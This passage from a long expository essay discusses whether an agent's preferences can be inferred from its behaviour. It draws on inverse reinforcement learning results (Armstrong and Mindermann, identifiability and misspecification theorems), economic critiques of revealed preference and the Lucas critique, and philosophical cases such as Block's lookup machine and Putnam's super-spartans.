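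Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count how long a program takes to run. The indifferent pair is still among the simplest, since its planner doesn't need to use the reward. The other two are as well, if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards instead of just receiving the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but other strange pairs could divide the complexity as evenly as required.

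### What is proved and what is argued

These results don't yet show that the simplest pair is a bad one. Simplicity priors typically halve a hypothesis's weight for every additional bit, so a hypothesis only ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as probable. If the sensible account of Alice were the simplest, even a slightly longer degenerate pair could have very little weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires the sensible account to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and they call this claim a conjecture.

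| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| A pair and its negation are about equally complex | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| The pair we would consider sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjectured |

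A language is *reasonable* here if a few basic operations, such as negating a pair or building a degenerate pair from a policy, add at most c bits, where c is small. The two middle results follow almost directly from this definition. The substantive assumption is that ordinary programming languages are reasonable in this sense, which is plausible because finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop. But someone could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible account of Alice and every other pair takes millions of characters. Computer scientists have no agreed definition that excludes such languages.

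One of the three arguments for the conjecture is that the details of human irrationality are complicated. In a study of anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to state the size of every such bias in every situation.

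Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements about what counts as a bias vary between people in ways that the policy doesn't determine. American and Indian participants in one study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational choice in some well-known gambles, and may change their minds after hearing an argument. Someone's description of Alice's biases would therefore contain information about the person describing her. Finally, they argue that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long looked for a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour, without success.

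### Could Occam's razor be enough?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has objected that none of these arguments supports the conjecture very well. The sensible pair's complexity should be compared with the length of the shortest program for the policy. Human behaviour comes from a huge, messy brain, so we should expect any program that reproduces it to be complicated. The shortest such program might first calculate what the person wants and then apply her biases. In that case, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible pair, because their shortest programs would contain the sensible pair.

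Kokotajlo thinks that if Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments were good, they would count equally against using Occam's razor in physics. The laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together produce its history, and they also contain information that the history doesn't, such as what would have happened if things had started differently. Even so, they may be the shortest description of that history. Similarly, a sensible pair of planner and reward function can contain more information than the policy without being more complex. Physics also has degenerate descriptions, such as an empty initial state with a law listing everything that ever happens, and physicists haven't finished finding the true laws either.

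This seems a good reply to the three arguments, though it doesn't show the conjecture is false. Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity won't be enough, partly because the simplest account of a human brain may have many components and no obvious division into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components represent what the person wants.

Armstrong has pointed out that the reply is weaker against the negated pair. Kokotajlo answers that one could also reverse parts of a physical theory in ways that cancel out, and nobody thinks this makes Occam's razor useless. A physicist can ignore such a reversal if it leaves every prediction unchanged, but the two pairs give opposite answers to someone who wants to know whether Alice likes the café.

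### If the observer assumes a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about the planner or the reward function that he can't derive from behaviour alone. People evidently make such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Evans and colleagues made some too, by considering only agents who discount in certain ways and tend to choose what they value more.

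Mathematicians have worked out how much behaviour reveals about an agent's reward function under the strong assumption that the planner is completely known. Suppose Alice follows the logit rule, cares only about reaching the café, which is worth 10, and can walk there through a park or along the high street. A rival reward function also gives her 3 for entering the park and takes away 3 for leaving it. If she goes through the park, she has to leave it to reach the café, so both reward functions give every complete walk the same total and predict the same choices.

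This is *potential shaping*. Its general form is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, E an average over what might happen next, and β the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. The function h can give any number to each situation. In the example it gives 3 to being in the park and 0 to everything else, and β is 1.

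*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem, due to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar and to Haoyang Cao and colleagues, that no amount of data on behaviour in a fixed environment can narrow down the reward function any further than this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of situations and actions. In that broader setting, the reward function can also change freely in cases that have no chance of arising.

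One reward function in this family requires no insight into the agent. Rawat and Rust point out that we can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. For the colleague on grey mornings, that gives ln 0.7 = −0.36 for taking the umbrella and ln 0.3 = −1.20 for leaving it. With λ set to 1, the logit rule converts these rewards back into 0.7 and 0.3. As with the greedy degenerate pair, we explain what she does by assuming that she wants to do it.

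Unlike the ambiguity between planners, this one can be resolved by watching the agent in different environments. Suppose the council builds a footbridge, so that setting off towards the park now takes Alice straight to the café. The rival reward function still gives her 3 for setting off but no longer takes it back, so it predicts that she will now favour the park route. If she cares only about the café, the bridge gives her no reason to favour that route. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing experts who plan over different periods can reveal both their rewards and how they discount future ones.

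Another solution is to assume that the reward for one action in each situation is known, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. Economists often do this, but Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is false, the inferred rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

Variety also matters when agents respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's policy. If the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies, the equations that relate the first player's behaviour to her rewards may have no unique solution.

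All these theorems depend on assuming the right planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the agent doesn't decide in the assumed way, the calculation still yields a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the agent's own. For instance, if an observer assumed Alice was immune to temptation, they would not correct that assumption however many more of her walks they watched.

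### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so it would be useful for an observer to learn an agent's planner from behaviour instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with a neural network in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer whose model allows only random mistakes can't infer that the student underestimated the work, and one whose model allows only impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

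The team first assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out planners that change arbitrarily from one task to the next, but not the negated pair, which can also be consistent across tasks. They therefore tried two further assumptions. One was that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks, and so can learn the planner from those tasks and use it in others. The other was that the agent is close to optimal, which they implemented by training the network to imitate an optimal agent and then letting it adjust to the observed behaviour.

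They tested these methods on simulated agents moving around grids with seven rewarded squares. Some agents were optimal, and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Because the team had created the agents, they knew the true rewards. They could measure how much true reward someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, and also how well each method predicted the agent's actions after the walls had moved. Here are the results for the optimal agent:

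| Method | Share of possible reward earned | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning formula, assumed in advance | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted best inferred almost worthless rewards, and the one that predicted worst inferred the best rewards. The low figure for the exact formula may be misleading, because several actions are often equally good and a method can easily pick a different one from the agent. The high accuracy in the last row is striking because the network was predicting behaviour in new layouts. The same method also predicted best for all the biased agents, and its inferred rewards earned 2.6 per cent every time. The network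 may have learned to predict each agent while hardly using the rewards, much like the indifferent planner.

Across twelve kinds of agent, learning the planner from known rewards earned 89.5 per cent of the possible reward on average, and starting from a near-optimal planner earned 86.4 per cent. The same kind of network earned 79.7 per cent when trained to assume a logit agent and 67.0 per cent when trained to assume an optimal one. So learning the agent's biases helped, provided that something else constrained the rewards. Shah and colleagues considered the results mixed, because replacing an exact planning formula with a neural network often lost more reward than learning the biases gained. They used no human data.

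Later work has developed the first of these assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards someone knows or can label. A program can then learn to infer rewards from behaviour without describing the planner. This moves the normative assumption into the labels. If Alice is one of the examples, somebody has to decide whether to label her as wanting the café or the doughnut.

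Another approach is to specify the possible biases but estimate their strength. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for biases in what people notice, and examines how much behaviour an observer would need to identify them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies the approach to three language models playing games about sharing money and protecting the environment. The utility function has weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The planner allows for discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action, choosing at random, and following the logit rule more or less closely.

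Abels and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations can trade off against one another. If a model contributes little to a shared fund, its preferences may give little weight to its partner, or its planning may ignore later rounds. They estimate everything together so that uncertainty about the planner carries over to the preferences. One trade-off remains however much data there is, because doubling every utility in the logit rule changes the probabilities exactly as doubling λ does. Behaviour therefore can't show whether an agent cares twice as much or chooses twice as carefully, so they fix the total size of the weights. They also require λ to be at least zero, which excludes an agent that tends to choose what it values less.

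Allowing for imperfect planning improved predictions of held-out behaviour. Models fitted to one game also helped to predict choices in the others, which is some evidence that the weights capture more than habits specific to one game. The team also told the language models what to value, using 24 different descriptions, and the inferred weights broadly matched these instructions. Where they differed, the language model may not have adopted the values it was given, or the method may have inferred its values incorrectly.

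### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern an observer who knows only what the agent does. In an appendix, they ask whether the observer could learn more from how the agent decides. In their example, another Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats every hand he could have except four tens. But Bob has been betting very confidently, as if he had them. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare hands.

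Alice may call because she wants to win the money and thinks that her cards are probably better. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she calls because his confidence makes her think she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call. The difference would appear in her procedure. If she wants to win, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to lose, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half.

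This helps only if the observer can tell which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning. He can guess from the variable names in a written program, but a brain has no such labels. He could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards, which is how we would normally find out what she wants. But that test also assumes something about her planner, because we would take for granted that someone who knowingly calls with a losing hand wants to lose.

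Evidence from inside the agent may not rule out the negated pair either. If one of Ku's translations from brain states into a decision algorithm mirrors the brain's causal processes, so does another that reverses the sign of every value and reverses the planner to match. Ku's charitable requirement that people's decisions should serve their utilities rules out the second translation.

Here that demand only breaks a tie, because both pairs predict the same acts. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a related contrast: Dennett ascribes desires to people to predict them better, whereas Armstrong wants to know their preferences to satisfy them. For Dennett's purpose, an observer who can already predict when Alice will stop for a doughnut may not need to decide whether she wanted one.

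## What goes wrong when a model fitted to past behaviour is put to other uses?

An observer might use a model of an agent to predict more of the same behaviour, to predict behaviour after something has changed, or to act on the agent's behalf. Models that are equally good for the first purpose can differ greatly in how well they serve the other two. For example, a model that predicts when Alice will stop for a doughnut may not predict what she will do if the shop closes, or help someone order lunch for her.

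The colleague may dislike getting wet but sometimes forget her umbrella, or she may just take whatever stands by the door. An observer who never sees her hallway gets the same forecast from both explanations, and held-out mornings can't separate them, because nothing about the hallway was different on those mornings. But the two models disagree about other situations:

| Situation | She dislikes getting wet | She takes whatever stands by the door |
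|---|---|---|
| An ordinary grey morning | Takes the umbrella with probability 0.7 | Takes the umbrella with probability 0.7 |
| Her flatmate moves the umbrella stand upstairs | Still takes it on most grey mornings | Leaves it behind |
| Someone gives her a good raincoat | Takes it less often | Takes it as often as before |
| A friend offers to keep a spare umbrella for her at work | Is glad of the offer | The model gives no answer |

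The observer would learn more from one morning with the stand upstairs than from another year of ordinary mornings. The last row is harder to test. The second model contains no desire about the rain, so however well it predicts, the friend can't use it to work out whether a spare umbrella would do her any good.

### When circumstances change

Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that economists were making a similar mistake with whole economies. He accepted that their models forecast well over short periods, but objected to using them to compare government policies, because people's behaviour depends partly on their expectations, which a new policy can change.

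In one of his examples, a worker spends 90 per cent of what she thinks her long-run income is. She estimates that income from her past pay, giving 40 per cent of the weight to the latest month and less to each earlier one. A model fitted to her spending will predict it well as long as her pay varies as it always has. But if her employer announces a permanent rise of 100 a month, she can spend 90 more straight away, while the fitted model predicts 36 more in the first month, 58 in the second and 71 in the third.

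The more famous example is the *Phillips curve*, a relationship in which unemployment is lower and output higher when prices rise faster. Many forecasting models implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed how this policy could fail even if the past relationship was real.

Imagine a baker who sees the price of bread go up. If only bread has become dearer, she should bake more. If all prices have risen equally, her bread buys no more than before and she has no reason to. She can't yet see the other prices, so she assumes that it is partly one and partly the other. Averaged over all sellers, this gives

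output above normal = b · s · (inflation − expected inflation),

where b is how strongly sellers respond when their own goods become relatively dearer, and s is the share of a surprise price rise that they attribute to their own market. If V is the variance of prices between markets and W the variance of the general price level around what people expect, then s = V/(V + W).

Suppose b is 1, V and W are equal, and everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent. In years when inflation is 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above normal. A forecaster who has watched this for decades might advise the government to hold inflation at 4 per cent. But once sellers expect 4 per cent, there is no surprise and output returns to normal. The slope s can also change. If a new policy makes inflation more erratic and W triples, s falls from a half to a quarter, and a surprise of a given size changes output by half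 as much as before.

Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. An investment tax credit lowers the cost of new equipment, and the standard forecasts assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. A temporary credit is more like a sale, which encourages firms to buy before it ends. In his model, the ratio of the true effect of switching on the credit to the standard forecast is

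(1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)) / (r + d),

where r is the cost of capital, d the yearly rate at which equipment wears out, q the chance that an absent credit appears next year, and p the chance that an existing one continues. With r at 0.14 and d at 0.15, a credit that is usually absent for five years and then lasts for one has 4.5 times the forecast effect. This assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a somewhat smaller ratio if they took longer.

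Forecasters had kept their short-term forecasts accurate by adjusting their equations after recent errors and largely ignoring data from before 1947. Lucas thought this was sensible for forecasting. But if an equation drifts a little every year, someone who keeps correcting it can be nearly right about next year without knowing where the equation will be in twenty years. He concluded that short-term success was no evidence that the models could be used to evaluate policies.

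To forecast the effects of a change, a model has to separate what the change will affect from what it will leave alone. In the baker example, b stays the same while expected inflation moves. The forecaster also has to know what people will expect. Lucas therefore thought that economists could forecast the effects of stable, well-understood rules, but not of one-off measures or attempts to fool people. Even this may be optimistic. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that other economists have shown Lucas's own strategy to be open to his criticism. One way to see the problem is that if governments change their rules from time to time, people will come to expect that too.

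Lucas's critique requires that some part of the model stay true after the change, and that part could be a habit. The critique therefore doesn't require modelling people as rational, though Lucas himself assumed that they forecast as well as their information allows. If the colleague takes whatever stands by the door, she will still do so after the stand moves upstairs. A model in which she weighs getting her clothes wet against having her hands full would then give the wrong forecast.

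### Choosing for someone else

Economists have traditionally worked out what is good for people by *revealed preference*. If someone chooses x when she could have had y, they infer that she prefers x and that a planner who wants to help her should give her x. The method assumes that she chooses rationally, so it counts her mistakes as preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell the same product under different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. By revealed preference, such a customer prefers the more expensive tariff, and a relative who took over her account should keep her on it.

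Choices can fail to show what makes a person better off even when she makes no mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe a person who always shares with others if she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid feeling guilty, in which case she would be happier if the chance never arose. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but a friend deciding whether to ask her for something needs to know which is true. Letting her choose whether to be asked might not settle it, since she could feel guilty about avoiding the request.

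Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a welfare criterion that relies on people's choices without explaining them. They distinguish the options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect someone's choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to her welfare. Examples include how the options are presented and when she has to choose. Roughly, x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

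A well-known experiment on coffee mugs shows how this works. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and then considered selling it back valued it at $7.12. Suppose one person had both valuations:

| Sum offered | Choosing between the mug and the money | Selling a mug she already has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
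| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | The mug is better for her |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | None |
| $9 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | The money is better for her |

Under weak assumptions, these verdicts never form a cycle, and no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some of her choices. But the criterion also accepts any mistake she makes consistently. If the energy customer chose the more expensive tariff no matter how it was presented, that tariff would count as better for her.

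Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow a planner to discard some choices, such as those made when someone has confused or manipulated the chooser, but it is hard to know which to discard. They discuss a person who chooses x over y if the rewards are immediate, but y over x if she has to decide in advance. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it free of temptation. Others would trust the later one because she could appreciate the reward properly only when it was in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the pattern of her choices can't settle which one to trust.

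### Finding a mistake in a bet

Kőszegi and Rabin are more willing to say that people make mistakes, and think further choices can reveal those mistakes. Their method in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) has three steps. The observer makes a minimal assumption about preferences, usually that the person would rather have more money, and uses bets to find out what she believes. He then compares her beliefs with the actual probabilities. If they differ, he looks for a general theory of the mistake that also explains her behaviour elsewhere.

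Suppose a woman bets on a fair coin after seeing it land several times:

| Flips so far | Bet she takes | Bet she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |

In both rows, the bet she takes is worth $102.50 on average and the bet she turns down is worth $105. After three heads, she gives up $35 if the coin lands heads to gain $30 if it lands tails. If each dollar matters equally to her, she must think that tails has a probability of more than 54 per cent. Even if some dollars matter more to her than others, she must think tails more likely than heads, as long as a given sum is worth the same to her however the coin lands. She seems to believe the *gambler's fallacy*, that tails is due after a run of heads.

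The observer can now learn which fruit she prefers. Suppose that after three heads she is offered two bets on the next flip. The first gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails, and the second gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She chooses the first. Since she expects tails, she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges, so someone buying fruit for her should buy oranges. An observer who assumed that she understood coins would have to explain her bets by a taste for betting against the last few flips, and could then learn nothing about fruit from her choice.

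The method assumes that money is worth the same to her whether the coin lands heads or tails. The observer of the free tickets couldn't safely assume the same about the weather, because the colleague might have wanted her dollar for the ice-cream stand. The assumption is much safer for coins, because it would fail only if she had what Kőszegi and Rabin call a "wacky" set of preferences.

People can also bet on what they will do themselves. Suppose a diner bets that she will order a full meal next week if she is hungry when she bets, and a starter if she is full, but her actual order depends only on how hungry she is next week. She has underestimated how much her tastes will change. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study with a similar pattern, in which long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a fixed future time. Those who were satiated when asked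 valued it less than those who were deprived, though both groups had years of experience with craving.

In all these cases, the observer can compare a belief with something outside the person, such as the coin's actual probability or the meal she eventually orders. The observer has no such standard for how much a mug should be worth to her. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that defining a mistake is philosophically difficult. If someone chooses x over y, an observer cannot learn from any data whether she would have been happier choosing y from the same two options.

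### How accurate must the account of mistakes be?

Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, reports that economists increasingly model people's welfare separately from the forces that lead them to choose unwisely. Programs that infer reward functions from behaviour need to separate the two as well. Without assumptions about how someone pursues what she wants, a program is unlikely to help her reliably. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anything it did could be at least half as bad as the worst possible error. But any account of someone's biases will be partly wrong, so it matters how much damage a small error in it can do.

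*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which misunderstanding an agent's irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. One simulated agent could see only a few steps ahead, so it went to a nearby reward without noticing another further away. An observer who assumed the agent followed the logit rule would conclude that the distant reward couldn't be much larger.

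Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether improving the model of the person always improves the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by *KL divergence*, the average log-likelihood lost by predicting from the model rather than from the true probabilities.

Suppose taking the umbrella is worth 0.5 more to the colleague than leaving it, but habit gives it an extra pull of 0.35, so she takes it 70 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the logit rule with λ = 1 and knows nothing about the habit will infer that taking it is worth 0.85 more to her. The observer's model correctly predicts how often she takes the umbrella, but overstates the strength of her preference by 70 per cent.

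The main theorem in Hong and colleagues' paper limits how bad this can get. If the true and assumed models satisfy a smoothness condition, then

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence,

where c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward. In the umbrella example, c is about 0.21. Given the true value of 0.5, the assumed model predicts the umbrella 62 per cent of the time, which is a KL divergence of 0.013 from her actual 70 per cent. The theorem therefore allows a squared error of up to 0.13, and the actual one is 0.12. The guarantee is much weaker for very predictable people. If the range of possible rewards included one at which she took the umbrella 99 times in 100, c would be at most about 0.01, and the same divergence would allow an error some twenty times as large.

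Without the smoothness condition, there may be no useful limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be. Hong and colleagues prove that when the possible actions form a continuous range, there is always a possible person whose behaviour almost exactly matches the model but whose reward is very different from the one inferred. Suppose people pick any number between 0 and 1, and those who like high numbers tend to pick high ones. If someone picks 0.9, the model infers that she likes high numbers. But people who like low numbers may be disproportionately drawn to a tiny interval around 0.9. The interval can be so narrow that they hardly ever pick a number in it, yet a pick of exactly 0.9 could be strong evidence that someone likes low numbers. Hong and colleagues built this case around the recorded data and think it is unlikely in practice.

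Their experiments support that view. They simulated agents that overestimated their control or cared too little about the future, and small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people landing a spacecraft in a computer game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the team gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation, its estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. The estimate was bound to be right once the assumed model and the imitation were identical, but it also didn't suddenly get worse along the way, which is the more useful finding. However, the team had to infer only one unknown number, and a person's values are far more complicated.

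The type of error can matter more than its size. Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse this problem mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if an observer using the logit rule thinks that λ is 2 when it is really 1, every difference in utility they infer will be half the true one, but they will still rank all the person's options correctly, including gambles.

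Now suppose a man takes a reward worth 6 today over one worth 10 tomorrow, because he halves the value of anything a day away. An observer who thinks he cares equally about both days will conclude that he values the second reward at less than 6. If both rewards are available today, that observer will choose the first for him, although he would prefer the second. The earlier observer was also wrong by a factor of two, but that error did not lead to bad advice.

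Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward function fits the behaviour, whereas *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats ambiguity and false assumptions together. The two problems can make each other worse. In the earlier example, Alice gained 3 on entering the park and lost 3 on leaving, so an observer could ignore both. But if she halves the value of each later step, the loss counts for only 1.5 when she decides whether to enter, and the park becomes more attractive. An observer who didn't know that she discounts would still ignore both, and so would treat two reward functions as interchangeable even though they lead her to take different routes.

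Since 2025, some researchers, including Abels et al. in their study of language models, have tried to reduce these errors by estimating biases and preferences together. The study's better predictions don't by themselves show that the inferred preferences are closer to the truth, since the observer who didn't know about the colleague's habit already predicted her perfectly.

A good model of someone's mistakes can also be used against them. *Steering Fallible Consumers*, a paper listed on Kőszegi's home page, analyses websites that direct shoppers towards products they are likely to buy. It concludes that steering is typically harmful when the website has good information about a shopper's mistakes.

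### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Infante and colleagues object to a more basic step in this work, which they call *preference purification*. Economists observe inconsistent choices, treat the inconsistency as an error, and try to recover the preferences the person would have acted on without it. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who do this are imagining a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, with consistent preferences that our faulty psychology stops us from acting on. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

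In one thought experiment, a man has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. His counterpart's intelligence and memory would help him compare energy tariffs, but it isn't obvious that they would tell him how much he wants cake, so the cake's position may influence him too.

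The objection has practical consequences. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a physician who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The physician would use prospect theory to describe the patient's answers to a survey about hypothetical risks, then remove the distortions the theory describes and choose by expected utility.

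Suppose the patient had said that living with his illness would be exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of full recovery and a 10 per cent chance of death. An operation offers a 75 per cent chance of recovery and a 25 per cent chance of death. Let full recovery be worth 1 and death 0. Purely for illustration, we can use the probability weights of the students in Zurich, who gave a 90 per cent chance a weight of about 0.61 and would have given a 75 per cent chance about 0.47.

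| How the physician reads the survey | Value of living with the illness | Value of the operation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient maximises expected utility | 0.90 | 0.75 | Don't operate |
| He weights chances as the students did, and she keeps his weights | 0.61 | 0.47 | Don't operate |
| He weights chances as the students did, and she corrects his weights | 0.61 | 0.75 | Operate |

The corrected model recommends an operation that has a one in four chance of killing the patient, and that he would have refused. The recommendation may be right if he had misjudged what 90 per cent means. But he may have understood the figure and cared about being safe.

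Infante and colleagues' objection seems strong in cases like this one and the mug, but weak where there is an independent standard. They accept that choosing a more expensive tariff for the same energy can reasonably be called a mistake, and the gambler's fallacy seems to be another. Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that purification doesn't need an inner agent if we understand rationality as structural rather than procedural. Roughly, this means judging whether someone's attitudes fit together, without supposing that a hidden process of reasoning produced them.

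People may also supply a standard themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then gave them choices between lotteries. When participants' choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, many revised the choices to fit it. This is a better reason for calling the original choices mistakes than an economist's preference for consistency. But a person can usually remove an inconsistency by changing either of two choices, and the axiom doesn't determine which.

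An unconscious patient can't revise his answers, and his physician needs an accurate account of how he weighs probabilities, because without one she would value life with his illness at 0.90 rather than 0.61. But that account fits his answers whether he misjudged the risks or wanted to be safe, and she has a reason to correct his weights only if he misjudged the risks.

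## Is the best predictor of behaviour a model of a mind?

The physician's account of her patient predicted his answers but did not settle what produced them. She at least knew that he had a mind. Some philosophers have described things that behave just as a thinking person would but seem to have no beliefs or desires, even though an observer predicts them best by ascribing both. Others have described people whose feelings never show in their behaviour.

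### A reply for every conversation

The best-known case is a machine built to pass the *Turing test*, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block supposes that the test lasts an hour, which allows only finitely many possible conversations. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep the answers convincing, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

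When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block thinks this machine, which never does anything else, has "the intelligence of a toaster". But it will answer sensibly whatever the judge types, and the judge could hardly predict its answers better than by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants.

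The bare list of the colleague's ten mornings was useless for prediction because it didn't cover the eleventh. Block's list covers everything that could happen within the hour, so we can't dismiss it for that reason.

Block argues against the claim that a capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say is enough for intelligence, by which he means thinking at all rather than being clever. Older counterexamples to behaviourism don't refute this claim, because a paralysed person, or one who pretends to be stupid, has no disposition to give sensible answers but still has the capacity. It is also hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, but Block offers his machine as an example.

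If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. An observer who models Jones as a grandmaster will predict his moves well, but the model is true only of his opponents.

The obvious objection is the size of the list. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows for 100 sentences in an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but it still needs around 10⁷⁵⁰ entries if the judge speaks 50 times. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be logically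 possible.

### A puppet and a people who never wince

Block argues that the same trick would work for a robot, as long as its senses could register only a finite number of different inputs. Christopher Peacocke imagined a similar case, which Byrne describes and criticises in *Interpretivism*. A computer on Mars operates a human body that has no brain, using a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given any history and any present stimulation. The body would talk and flinch as a person would. Peacocke concludes that it is "just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

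Byrne finds the verdict debatable. The example doesn't need anyone else to be controlling the body, although talk of Mars and marionettes invites us to imagine someone. He thinks our opinion of the body's mental life shouldn't change if the computer were the size of a brain and sat inside the skull. He also points out that someone who ties the truth about beliefs to an ideal interpreter's judgement can let that interpreter know about the computer. This saves the general idea, but the interpreter then has to consider more than how well her model predicts.

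Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, describes the opposite case. His *super-spartans* feel pain and dislike it as we do, but they think it important not to show it. After years of training, they never wince, scream, sweat or grit their teeth, and if they mention pain at all, they do so in a pleasant voice. To answer the objection that their untrained children would still cry, Putnam supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking the language and sharing their parents' opinions. Block mentions a more extreme version, the super-super-spartans, who have none of the dispositions that behaviourists associate with pain.

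Putnam compares pain to a disease. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they said that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. He argues that pain, similarly, is whatever normally causes wincing and screaming, so someone could be in pain without doing either, or do both without being in pain.

| Case | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Block's machine | The capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence |
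| Peacocke's body | Behaving like a person in every circumstance is enough for having beliefs and desires |
| Putnam's super-spartans | Being in pain requires some tendency to show it |

None of these cases threatens the weaker claim that behaviour is usually good evidence about a mind.

### Could a lookup machine exist?

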